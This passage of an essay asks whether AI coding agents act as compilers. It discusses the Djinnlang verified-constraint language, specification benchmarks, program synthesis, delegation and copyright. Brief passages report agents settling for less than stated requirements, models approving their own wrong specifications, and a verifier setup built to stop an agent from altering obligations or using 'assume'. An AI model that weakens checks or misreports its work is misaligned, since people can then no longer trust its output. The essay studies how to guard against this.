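Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, offer a way to do that without English. A Djinnlang programmer writes only constraints, which are formal statements about how a program's output relates to its input. Compilation has four stages:

1. An ordinary program, the translator, turns the constraints into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking proofs about code. It also lists the statements that need proof, called proof obligations, and leaves blanks for the code and the proofs.
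2. A coding agent fills in the blanks.
3. The Dafny verifier checks the result. If it rejects anything, the agent reads the complaints and tries again.
4. The Dafny compiler turns the accepted code into a program that a computer can run.

The agent can't succeed by changing the obligations it has to meet. Before each check, the translator regenerates the constraints from the programmer's file and confirms that the wording of every obligation is unchanged. It also rejects solutions that contain commands such as `assume`, which would make Dafny accept a statement without proof.

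Here is a Djinnlang function that finds the largest number in a list:

```
func max(numbers: seq<int>) -> r: int
requires |numbers| >= 1:
    r in numbers
    for x in numbers:
        x <= r
```

The first line names the input, a sequence of whole numbers, and the result, r. The second limits the function to lists with at least one number. The other three lines are the constraints that r must be in the list and that no number in the list may be greater than r. The `for` means "for every" and is not a loop, and the text gives no method for finding r. The agent might go through the list and keep track of the largest number so far, or sort the list and take the last one.

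### Exactly one answer

People have written constraints like these for decades. Henniger and colleagues add a requirement that the constraints leave exactly one output for each valid input. Let x̄ stand for the inputs, pre(x̄) for the condition in the `requires` line, and q(x̄, o) for the statement that output o meets all the constraints for those inputs. The agent must prove that the constraints are unambiguous:

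∀x̄, o₁, o₂. pre(x̄) ∧ q(x̄, o₁) ∧ q(x̄, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

The sign ∧ means "and". In words, if two outputs both meet the constraints for the same valid input, they are the same output. The agent must also prove that an output exists, where ∃o means "there is an o":

∀x̄. pre(x̄) ⇒ ∃o. q(x̄, o)

Both hold for `max`. Suppose o₁ and o₂ both meet the constraints. Since o₁ is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds o₂, o₁ is at most o₂. Likewise, o₂ is at most o₁, so they are equal. An output exists because every non-empty list of whole numbers has a largest member. Without the `requires` line, the existence proof would fail because an empty list has no member for r to equal.

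Without the line `r in numbers`, the result for the list 3, 8, 5 may still be 8, but 9 and 1,000 also meet the remaining constraint. The unambiguity proof is then impossible, because 8 and 9 are different outputs for the same input. All the other obligations can still succeed. An output exists, and an agent could write a function that returns the largest number plus one and prove that it meets the constraint. An ordinary verifier would accept that function, but Djinnlang rejects the program, and the programmer has to specify more.

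A different mistake shows why the existence proof is also needed. If the programmer types `x < r` instead of `x <= r`, then r must be in the list and also greater than everything in it, including itself, so no output can meet the specification. The unambiguity condition still holds trivially, because there are never two outputs to compare, but the existence proof fails.

Djinnlang also has a less strict construct, relations, which may allow many outputs but never run by themselves. One relation might describe all the ways to reorder a list. A sorting function can require a reordering in which no number is smaller than the one before it, and for whole numbers only one list qualifies. Similarly, the rules of Sudoku form a relation between a puzzle and its solutions. If there are several solutions, a solver has to specify which one it returns.

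The requirement would have helped the owner of the rehearsal rooms, whose cancelled bookings disappeared from a page when an agent rebuilt the program. If a Djinnlang constraint required only that the page list "all bookings", the compiler would reject the program, because a page with cancelled bookings and a page without them would both meet the constraint. The constraints would have to specify whether to include cancelled bookings, and a new refund rule could not then change that by accident.

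The drawback is that the programmer must also decide everything else, down to the wording of error messages. Henniger and colleagues suggest that later versions might leave that wording to the model.

### What two models produced

Henniger and colleagues tested Djinnlang with three programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, each met all 256 proof obligations. Each then had one round to make its programs faster. The table shows how long each improved program took on one demanding job.

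| Program | Lines of Djinnlang | Obligations | Job | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 61 | Hard puzzles | 0.13 s | 47.8 s |
| Compressor | 81 | 63 | 4 MB of text | 0.63 s | 25.6 s |
| Interpreter | 166 | 132 | A billion steps | 18.5 s | 189.3 s |

Codex took 33 minutes and cost about $47 in total, including the round of improvements. Claude Code took 21 hours and cost $1,026, of which $666 went on making the programs faster. The dollar figures are estimates from list prices, since the work ran on flat-rate subscriptions. Claude Code took more than six hours to produce a first accepted version of the compressor alone. Henniger and colleagues admit that this is absurd for a compiler, but point out that writing such proofs by hand would take far longer. They see Djinnlang as best suited to programs that people write once and rely on for years.

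The constraints are not obviously shorter than ordinary code. The three Djinnlang files total 317 lines, and Codex's first versions of the programs had 335, excluding proofs. Constraints save more lines when the program has to be fast. Claude Code's fast interpreter has 1,440 lines of code, while the constraints describing what it does have 166, and nobody has to read the code to know what the interpreter computes.

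The largest test was Djinnlang's own translator, which its makers wrote in Djinnlang. Its 4,088 lines produced 2,106 obligations. GPT-6 Astra proved them all in almost 32,000 lines over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. While the constraints were still in draft, mistakes in them made four obligations impossible to prove. This is good evidence that the method finds errors made by people as well as by models. To get started, Henniger and colleagues had a model write a temporary translator in Python and checked its output by hand. The finished translator then reproduced its own obligations exactly and checked its own proofs.

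### Why this is a compiler

Djinnlang fits the definition of a compiler. The constraints and the rules of logic determine the acceptable outputs before the agent starts, and the verifier rejects any code that lacks a proof that its output satisfies q. The agent can be unpredictable because it affects whether an accepted program appears, how long this takes and how fast the program runs, but not what the program computes.

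The unambiguity proof is also why the programmer can discard the code. Suppose one model writes the function f, another writes g, and the verifier accepts both. Then q(x̄, f(x̄)) and q(x̄, g(x̄)) hold for every valid input, so by unambiguity f(x̄) = g(x̄). The two Sudoku solvers differ in length and enormously in speed, but the proofs guarantee that they return the same grid for every puzzle, whereas tests could only make this likely.

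Henniger and colleagues treat the unambiguity requirement as the key to making a model part of a compiler, but a compiler may not need it. A C compiler may call `f()` and `g()` in either order. Likewise, a system that accepted `max` without `r in numbers` and returned 9 would still be a compiler, since 9 meets the constraint as written. Djinnlang is a compiler because of its verifier. The unambiguity requirement lets people use its output without reading it, because it removes choices they would probably care about.

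A Djinnlang compilation can also end without an answer. If the agent finds neither a proof nor a counterexample before time runs out, the programmer can't tell whether the constraints are contradictory, the proof is hard, or the model is too weak. This never happened with the four programs. A timeout would not break the guarantee, but a C compiler usually gives a more useful reason for rejecting a program.

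### What the proofs leave out

The guarantee doesn't cover speed or memory use. Before the round of improvements, Codex's Sudoku solver had not finished the hard puzzles after 15 minutes. Its compressor crashed almost immediately on all three timing jobs because it ran out of the memory used to track unfinished function calls. Both programs had passed every proof. CompCert's guarantee for C has the same gap, but with an ordinary compiler the programmer chooses the method, so the program's speed is seldom as surprising. A Djinnlang programmer cannot yet ask for a fast program, or for one that takes the same time on every input, as cryptographic code must.

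The guarantee also depends on the tools that check the program. Leroy's construction requires a verified validator, and the Dafny verifier is not one. A mistake in Dafny, in Z3 (the automatic prover it relies on) or in the code that connects a program to the outside world could let a wrong program through. In this respect, Djinnlang is closer to gcc than to CompCert. Even the proof that the translator is correct shows only that it meets the constraints its makers wrote.

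Most importantly, no proof shows that the constraints are what the programmer wanted. Swapping the two sides of the last line in the earlier `max` example, so that it reads `r <= x`, makes the function return the smallest number in the list. There is exactly one such number, so the constraints are unambiguous and an output exists. An agent can write code that meets them, and the verifier will accept it because Dafny doesn't check the constraints against the function's name. `max` will then return 3 for the list 3, 8, 5.

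Subtler surprises are possible. One Djinnlang example defines converting text to a number as the reverse of printing a number, with a result of 0 for any text that printing a number could not produce. The definition is elegant and unambiguous, but it converts both "hello" and " 12", with a space in front, to 0, so a program that uses the function gets the same result for them as for "0". Another version in the same paper reports a failure instead.

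Henniger and colleagues recommend writing the same thing in several ways, so that a slip leads to a contradiction. In their constraints for printing a number, an extra line requires every character to be at most "9". If the programmer types 100 instead of 10 in the line that works out each digit, the two lines conflict and compilation fails. The mistaken `max` would also fail to compile if another line required r to be at least as large as the first number. This method catches slips but not mistaken beliefs, because someone who believes that customers should get 90% of the price back will write 90% each time.

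### From English to constraints

Most people who ask for software in English will not write constraints themselves. A model can write them instead, as models did for the three test programs, but Henniger and colleagues then checked those constraints carefully. Without such a check, the model still makes the design decisions that English leaves open, only one step earlier, when it writes the constraints.

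No algorithm can verify this step, because one side of the comparison is informal (Lahiri, 2024, *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization*). Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which keeps only the numbers that never repeat. Unambiguous constraints could express either reading. Djinnlang would make the model choose one, but it could not check whether the choice was correct.

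Researchers can still measure how often models get this step right if they start with English that has a settled meaning. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent had to turn each problem into a formal specification of the valid inputs and the correct outputs. The specification then had to accept every valid example in a hidden set and reject every invalid one. Contestants had devised many of the examples to break each other's programs.

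Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. The more lasting finding may be that writing the program was often easier than stating what it should do. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification, it could solve 153 in Python.

Many of the faulty specifications were too permissive. GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate would have been 77% if specifications only had to accept the valid examples. In an illustration from the paper, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, but the specification accepts any position where it occurs. Djinnlang would reject this specification without any tests, since a number that occurs three times has three acceptable answers.

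The unambiguity requirement would also catch an error that human experts missed. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats, but it didn't require the result to contain all the shared elements, so an empty list always satisfied it. Even the corrected version leaves the order open, and Djinnlang would require the specification to fix that too. The requirement therefore removes a common kind of mistake, but it wouldn't catch a specification that allows only a single, wrong answer, and it would reject a faithful specification of a problem that has several right answers.

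Other measurements look much worse, partly because they also test the ability to write proofs. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for 164 short programming exercises and then prove in Rocq that the specifications accepted known correct results. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28%. It succeeded on only 30% when given specifications that experts had written and reviewed, so the low score mostly reflects the difficulty of the proofs. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) tested 24 models on 40 tasks, and none of the models got every task right.

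It also matters whether the model sees the program before it writes the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models an English requirement and a C program that might not meet it. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. That figure may be too low for GPT-5.5, because the automatic check could not classify many of its more complicated specifications. However, 33 of the faulty programs passed verification against the specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for them. In 27 of these cases, the specification described the program's actual behavior instead of the required behavior.

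A specification may pass verification easily because it ignores the requirement. For one of the correct programs, the requirement describes a diamond of cells that grows by one layer at a time and asks for the number of cells. The program computes this as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied the formula into the specification. The verifier accepted it at once, but this proved only that the program computes its own formula. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it described the growth layer by layer, which was closer to the English, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof. Djinnlang avoids this problem because the constraints come first and the agent can't change them.

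The person who made the request is the final judge of the constraints, but may be unable to read them. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, asks the user about examples instead. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different results, and asks whether a particular result is right. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, the result should not contain repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers judged generated code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

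The newsletter post *New open tool* describes claimcheck, which uses a model to translate proved statements back into English without seeing the original requirement. The tool then compares the translation with the requirement and flags differences. People can read the translation, but models can miss differences too. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong.

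TiCoder generates questions only where its candidate programs disagree. If they all used the customer's time zone, the owner of the rehearsal rooms would never get a question about a Londoner who cancels a room in Tokyo on Friday evening, though the owner could easily answer it. The constraints could then lock the wrong time zone into every future build.

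## Is program synthesis or delegation a better description?

TiCoder writes several candidate programs and discards those that conflict with the user's answers. Computer scientists call this program synthesis, which means searching a space of programs for one that satisfies given constraints, and it is the obvious technical alternative to calling the model a compiler. People who use coding agents every day are more likely to compare them to an employee or a contractor. Haldar discusses a paper that compares programming with a language model to using a pair programmer, a search engine and a compiler, and finds that each comparison works in some situations and fails in others. The paper concludes that programming with a language model is a new way of programming altogether, which may be true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to read the code.

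### Searching for a program

In their survey *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) define synthesis partly by contrast with compilation. A typical compiler starts from fully specified code and follows its structure, so each multiplication or function call in the source leads to certain machine instructions. A synthesiser searches for a program that satisfies a set of constraints, which may be logical formulas, examples of inputs and outputs, an incomplete program or sentences in English.

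A program that searches can still be a compiler. CompCert searches for a workable arrangement of registers, and Gulwani and colleagues describe "superoptimisers", which look for a shorter version of a given function. The original function is the specification, so a tool that finds a faithful replacement both synthesises and compiles. Djinnlang also does both. The more important difference is that a compiler's source is fully specified.

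FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, shows what happens when the constraints are incomplete. The user types an example of the desired result, such as "Smith, J." next to "John Smith", and FlashFill looks for a small text-editing program that produces it. According to Gulwani and colleagues, millions of programs may fit this one example. The table shows what three of them would produce from another name.

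| Program | John Smith | Mary Ann Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Always write "Smith, J." | Smith, J. | Smith, J. |
| Second word, comma, first initial | Smith, J. | Ann, M. |
| Last word, comma, first initial | Smith, J. | Jones, M. |

All three programs satisfy the constraint, though most people would want the last. FlashFill can't infer this from one example. If the user changes "Ann, M." to "Jones, M.", the correction becomes a second example, and only the last program fits both.

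A coding agent that writes code, runs tests and tries again fits the definition of synthesis fairly well. Its constraints are the request and the tests, and it searches among the programs it could write in a language such as Python. Some older synthesisers use a similar method called counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a checker finds an input that the candidate program gets wrong, and the next candidate must handle that input correctly. An agent uses a failing test in much the same way, but its next version may break a test that passed before, so it has to rerun all the tests.

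The agent does much less searching than the name suggests, though. Gulwani and colleagues report that the best superoptimiser of the time could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs. Finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard way to compute a short fingerprint of a file, would have meant exploring 10⁵⁹⁴³. A language model can write MD5 straight away because its training data contained many versions of it. LEGO-Compiler allowed only five retries per function. When so few candidates are enough, the result depends mostly on the model's first guess, so "search" is a poor description of the process.

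The constraints are a bigger problem. A synthesiser succeeds once its program satisfies every constraint it received. By this standard, both cancellation pages for the rehearsal rooms succeed, although they differ on every open decision. An owner who tries both and keeps one is choosing between products based on wishes that weren't in the constraints. Agents can also weaken the constraints. They often write their own tests, and Wang and Zhang found that they sometimes settle for less than a stated requirement.

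Gulwani and colleagues knew that constraints are often incomplete, writing that users often don't imagine the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesis system. They conclude that synthesizing large applications is as much a problem of human-computer interaction as of algorithms. Synthesis is therefore a good description of an agent building the order-pricing program, whose specification and tests determine nearly all of its behavior, but it leaves out most of what can go wrong with the cancellation page.

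### How hard is synthesis from English?

Hans Hüttel argues in *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, that the difficulty of program synthesis limits what language models can do. Hüttel says that generating correct code from a specification is program synthesis, which is known to be hard even when the specification language is very simple. The column answers Matt Welsh, who predicted in the same magazine in January 2023 that programming would become obsolete.

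One such language consists only of types, which state what kinds of data a program takes and returns. Let A and B be any two kinds of data. The type A → B → A describes a program that takes an A and a B and returns an A. A program that returns its first input has this type. No program has the type A → B, because such a program would have to make a B out of an A without knowing anything about either. These cases are easy, but types can be long and deeply nested. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that deciding whether any program has a given type is PSPACE-complete for the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal programming language.

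PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. A problem in this class is PSPACE-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in the class into a case of it. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and researchers generally believe that no such method exists. Hüttel estimates that a specification of length n would likely require around 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, a specification of 100 symbols could then take about 40 trillion years.

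Hüttel's other example is a language of formulas about true and false values, such as "for every x there is a y that differs from x". This formula holds, and a program demonstrates it by swapping true and false. Deciding whether such formulas hold is also PSPACE-complete.

The argument extends to English because, Hüttel says, formal specification languages are parts of English apart from their notation. A machine that could produce a correct program from every English specification could also do so from every formal one, so synthesis from English can't be easier than synthesis from formal specifications. It is probably harder than Hüttel's examples suggest, since English can express almost any constraint. Gulwani and colleagues point out that synthesis from arbitrary constraints is undecidable, meaning no method can always find a program or establish that none exists.

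This argument is sound for worst cases, but a problem can be PSPACE-complete even if the cases people care about are easy. Hüttel lists methods based on Hindley–Milner type systems among those that sometimes need an unreasonable amount of time or memory. Yet compilers for OCaml and Haskell use such type systems every day without trouble, because the programs people write seldom resemble the worst case.

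The argument also applies to human programmers, unless people can solve problems that computers can't. If it showed that machines can't usefully program from English, it would also show that people can't, but people have done so professionally since the 1950s.

The evidence from 2026 also counts against Hüttel's practical conclusion that it is unreasonable to expect chatbots to become a general tool for program synthesis. The column describes chatbots that sometimes produced code that was "meaningless as well as useless". Since then, two models have met every proof obligation for Djinnlang's three test programs, and GPT-5.6 Luna has passed three quarters of the SWE-Clar tasks when given complete requirements. These results are consistent with the theorems, which don't rule out a method that usually succeeds and sometimes gives up.

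They do make it very unlikely that any agent could always find a correct program quickly, or always notice quickly that a client's rules contradict each other. A C compiler avoids this difficulty because the programmer has already supplied a method, and the compiler only has to translate it.

The cancellation page isn't hard in this sense, because a computer could write out all 256 versions of it. But that wouldn't show which one the owner wants. Hüttel thinks the real use of natural language in software development is in the conversations where developers and users work out the requirements, possibly with a language model's help. Hüttel doesn't count this as programming, but it is a large part of what happens between a client and a contractor.

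### A brief to a contractor

Delegation describes a request to a coding agent better than compilation or synthesis does, because it allows for expectations that nobody wrote down. Someone who hires a contractor provides a brief and expects the contractor to use judgement about whatever it leaves out, or to ask. If the contractor builds a cancellation page that pays the refund twice, they can't defend it by saying that the brief didn't forbid this. Thinking of the request as delegation also encourages programmers to inspect the agent's code before accepting it, as clients do with a contractor's work. The fact that programmers no longer read assembly isn't a good reason to skip that inspection.

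Trail of Bits recommends treating a model's output like code from a junior developer who is seeing the codebase for the first time. It advises reviewing the code thoroughly, testing it before merging, and checking that it solves the actual problem instead of a plausible-sounding one. This advice comes partly from Claude's mistaken repair of a function in Vendetect. The tool's developer, who had written the function months earlier, at first found Claude's explanation convincing. But the developer also knew that the function would never call itself more than a few times, so the danger Claude had identified could not arise. Trail of Bits compares work on old software to renovating a hundred-year-old building, where a contractor must find out which walls are load-bearing before knocking any down.

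The comparison with a *junior* developer quickly became outdated. Junior developers usually lack both technical skill and local knowledge. GPT-6 Astra can write the proofs for Djinnlang's translator, but it can't know who may delete a record at a particular clinic unless someone tells it or the information is in the files. It is more like an expert consultant on the first day of a job. By the second day, the consultant will remember the reviewer's comments and have picked up some of the firm's habits. A review doesn't change a model's weights, so anything the agent should remember has to go into a file or another store that it reads next time. Like a consultant, an agent can ask questions, but so far agents tend to stop asking too soon.

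Trail of Bits remarks that introducing a bug and misinterpreting a prompt are the same thing, but they are different between a client and a contractor. If the two have agreed that customers can cancel until the day before, and the program stops accepting cancellations three days before, the client can expect the contractor to fix it for free. If nobody mentioned a deadline, the client may have to pay for the change, and the two may argue about what a competent professional should have assumed. If they can't agree, the client can go to court.

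Unlike a human contractor, a language model agent can't sign a contract, take out insurance or owe anybody money. A junior developer probably couldn't pay for an expensive mistake either, but has a job to lose and an employer who answers for the work. With an agent, responsibility falls on the people who put the code into use and perhaps on the company that supplies the model, depending on the law and the terms of service. This is a good reason for tests of generated software to have a named, accountable party, as Dash insists. Delegation is a good description of how the user hands over decisions, but the user can't hand over responsibility for them as a client can.

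### Copyright as a test

Copyright law offers an outside test of these comparisons because courts have long had to decide whether someone who gives instructions is the author of what another person makes. Compiled code is an easy case in U.S. law. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021), in its manual of registration practices, views source code and object code, the compiled form, as "two representations of the same work". In one of the manual's hypothetical examples, a company applies to register both, and the Office registers the source code but rejects the separate claim for the object code. Object code produced by a computer program contains no human authorship beyond what is already in the source.

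The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make a user the output's author. It treats prompts as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. As an example, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring or expression, so Gemini supplied them, and it also added a human hand to hold the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different picture.

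The Office says that a user doesn't become an author by revising the prompt repeatedly or by selecting the best result. Fixing the random seed to make the picture repeatable probably wouldn't help either, because authorship, according to the report, depends on how much control the person has, not on whether the outcome is predictable.

The report relies on older cases about human helpers. In *Andrien*, the plaintiff had a printer rescale a collection of maps, reletter the street names and mark diving sites under detailed direction. The court held that the plaintiff was the author, explaining that a person who gives instructions counts as the author only if the helper's work is "rote or mechanical transcription." In *Payday*, a customer who had commissioned a program claimed to be its author. The court disagreed and compared supplying the idea for a program to supplying the disk it is stored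 on.

The printer's role was roughly that of a C compiler, and the programmer's role in *Payday* was roughly that of a coding agent. The U.S. Copyright Office does distinguish an agent from a human helper, because a client can oversee, direct and understand what a human artist does. It also accepts that AI systems might one day give users so much control that the systems' contribution becomes mechanical.

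These conclusions are narrower than many people think. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes people on social media who announce that they will copy AI-made work because it has no copyright. But the report says that people can have copyright in what they contribute themselves, such as creative changes to the output or their own text that is still recognisable in it. Someone who has a model translate their own handwritten C program into Python may therefore have a claim to the Python version that someone who wrote only a one-sentence request would not have.

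The difference matters to software companies. A client can buy the copyright in a program from the contractor who wrote it. An AI agent is not an author and can't enter into a contract, so if it wrote the program from prompts alone, there may be no copyright to buy. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are documenting their engineers' contributions and relying more on trade secrets.

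Anthropic faced this problem on 31 March 2026, when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, 90% of which AI had reportedly generated. In *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, Freire (2026) thinks that Anthropic may be able to claim copyright in the code, with significant caveats. Anthropic used legal notices to have more than 8,000 copies removed from GitHub. By then, a developer had used AI to translate the whole program into Python, and that version was still available in mid-April.

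Court rulings since the report have not established how much human direction is enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), a federal appeals court considered a picture that Stephen Thaler credited entirely to AI software and held that an author must be human. According to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026), the court expressly left open how much a person who uses AI as a tool must contribute, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

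*Allen v. Perlmutter* may answer that question. Jason Allen refined a picture with more than 600 prompts to Midjourney, but the Copyright Office still maintains that the AI system determined the final result (Brooks, 2026, *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*). Both sides have asked the court to decide without a trial, but the case was still pending in late November (Myers, 2026, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*).

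In September 2026, an appeals court ruled on AI-generated code in *Doe v. GitHub*, but it compared the code with the model's training data, not with the user's request. Programmers had complained that the coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without its copyright notices. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* reports that the court rejected this claim because the programmers themselves had described Copilot as generating new works, not as removing notices from existing ones. The court did not decide whether the output infringes copyright.

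A ruling on authorship would not establish whether a language model is a compiler. Copyright protects the particular way a program is written, and the U.S. Copyright Office will not register a program's algorithm, functions or logic. A compiler can change how a program is written as long as it keeps the program's behaviour, so the legal and technical tests can have opposite results. For example, the function `times2` is probably too short and obvious for copyright, but a compiler can still translate it correctly or incorrectly.

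In Djinnlang, the system is a compiler, but the programmer may not be the author of its output. The constraints for `max` determine the result for every list, while the agent chooses the method and variable names. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, the person who wrote the constraints would probably not be the author of the agent's code. Conversely, someone who creatively rewrites a model's code by hand may have copyright in the changes, but this doesn't make the model a compiler.

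Both tests depend on who filled the gaps in the instructions, but different gaps matter for each. The name of a variable may matter for copyright as expression, but it makes no difference for compilation. The refund deadline matters for compilation because it changes what the program does, but copyright doesn't cover it because a business rule is an idea that nobody can own.
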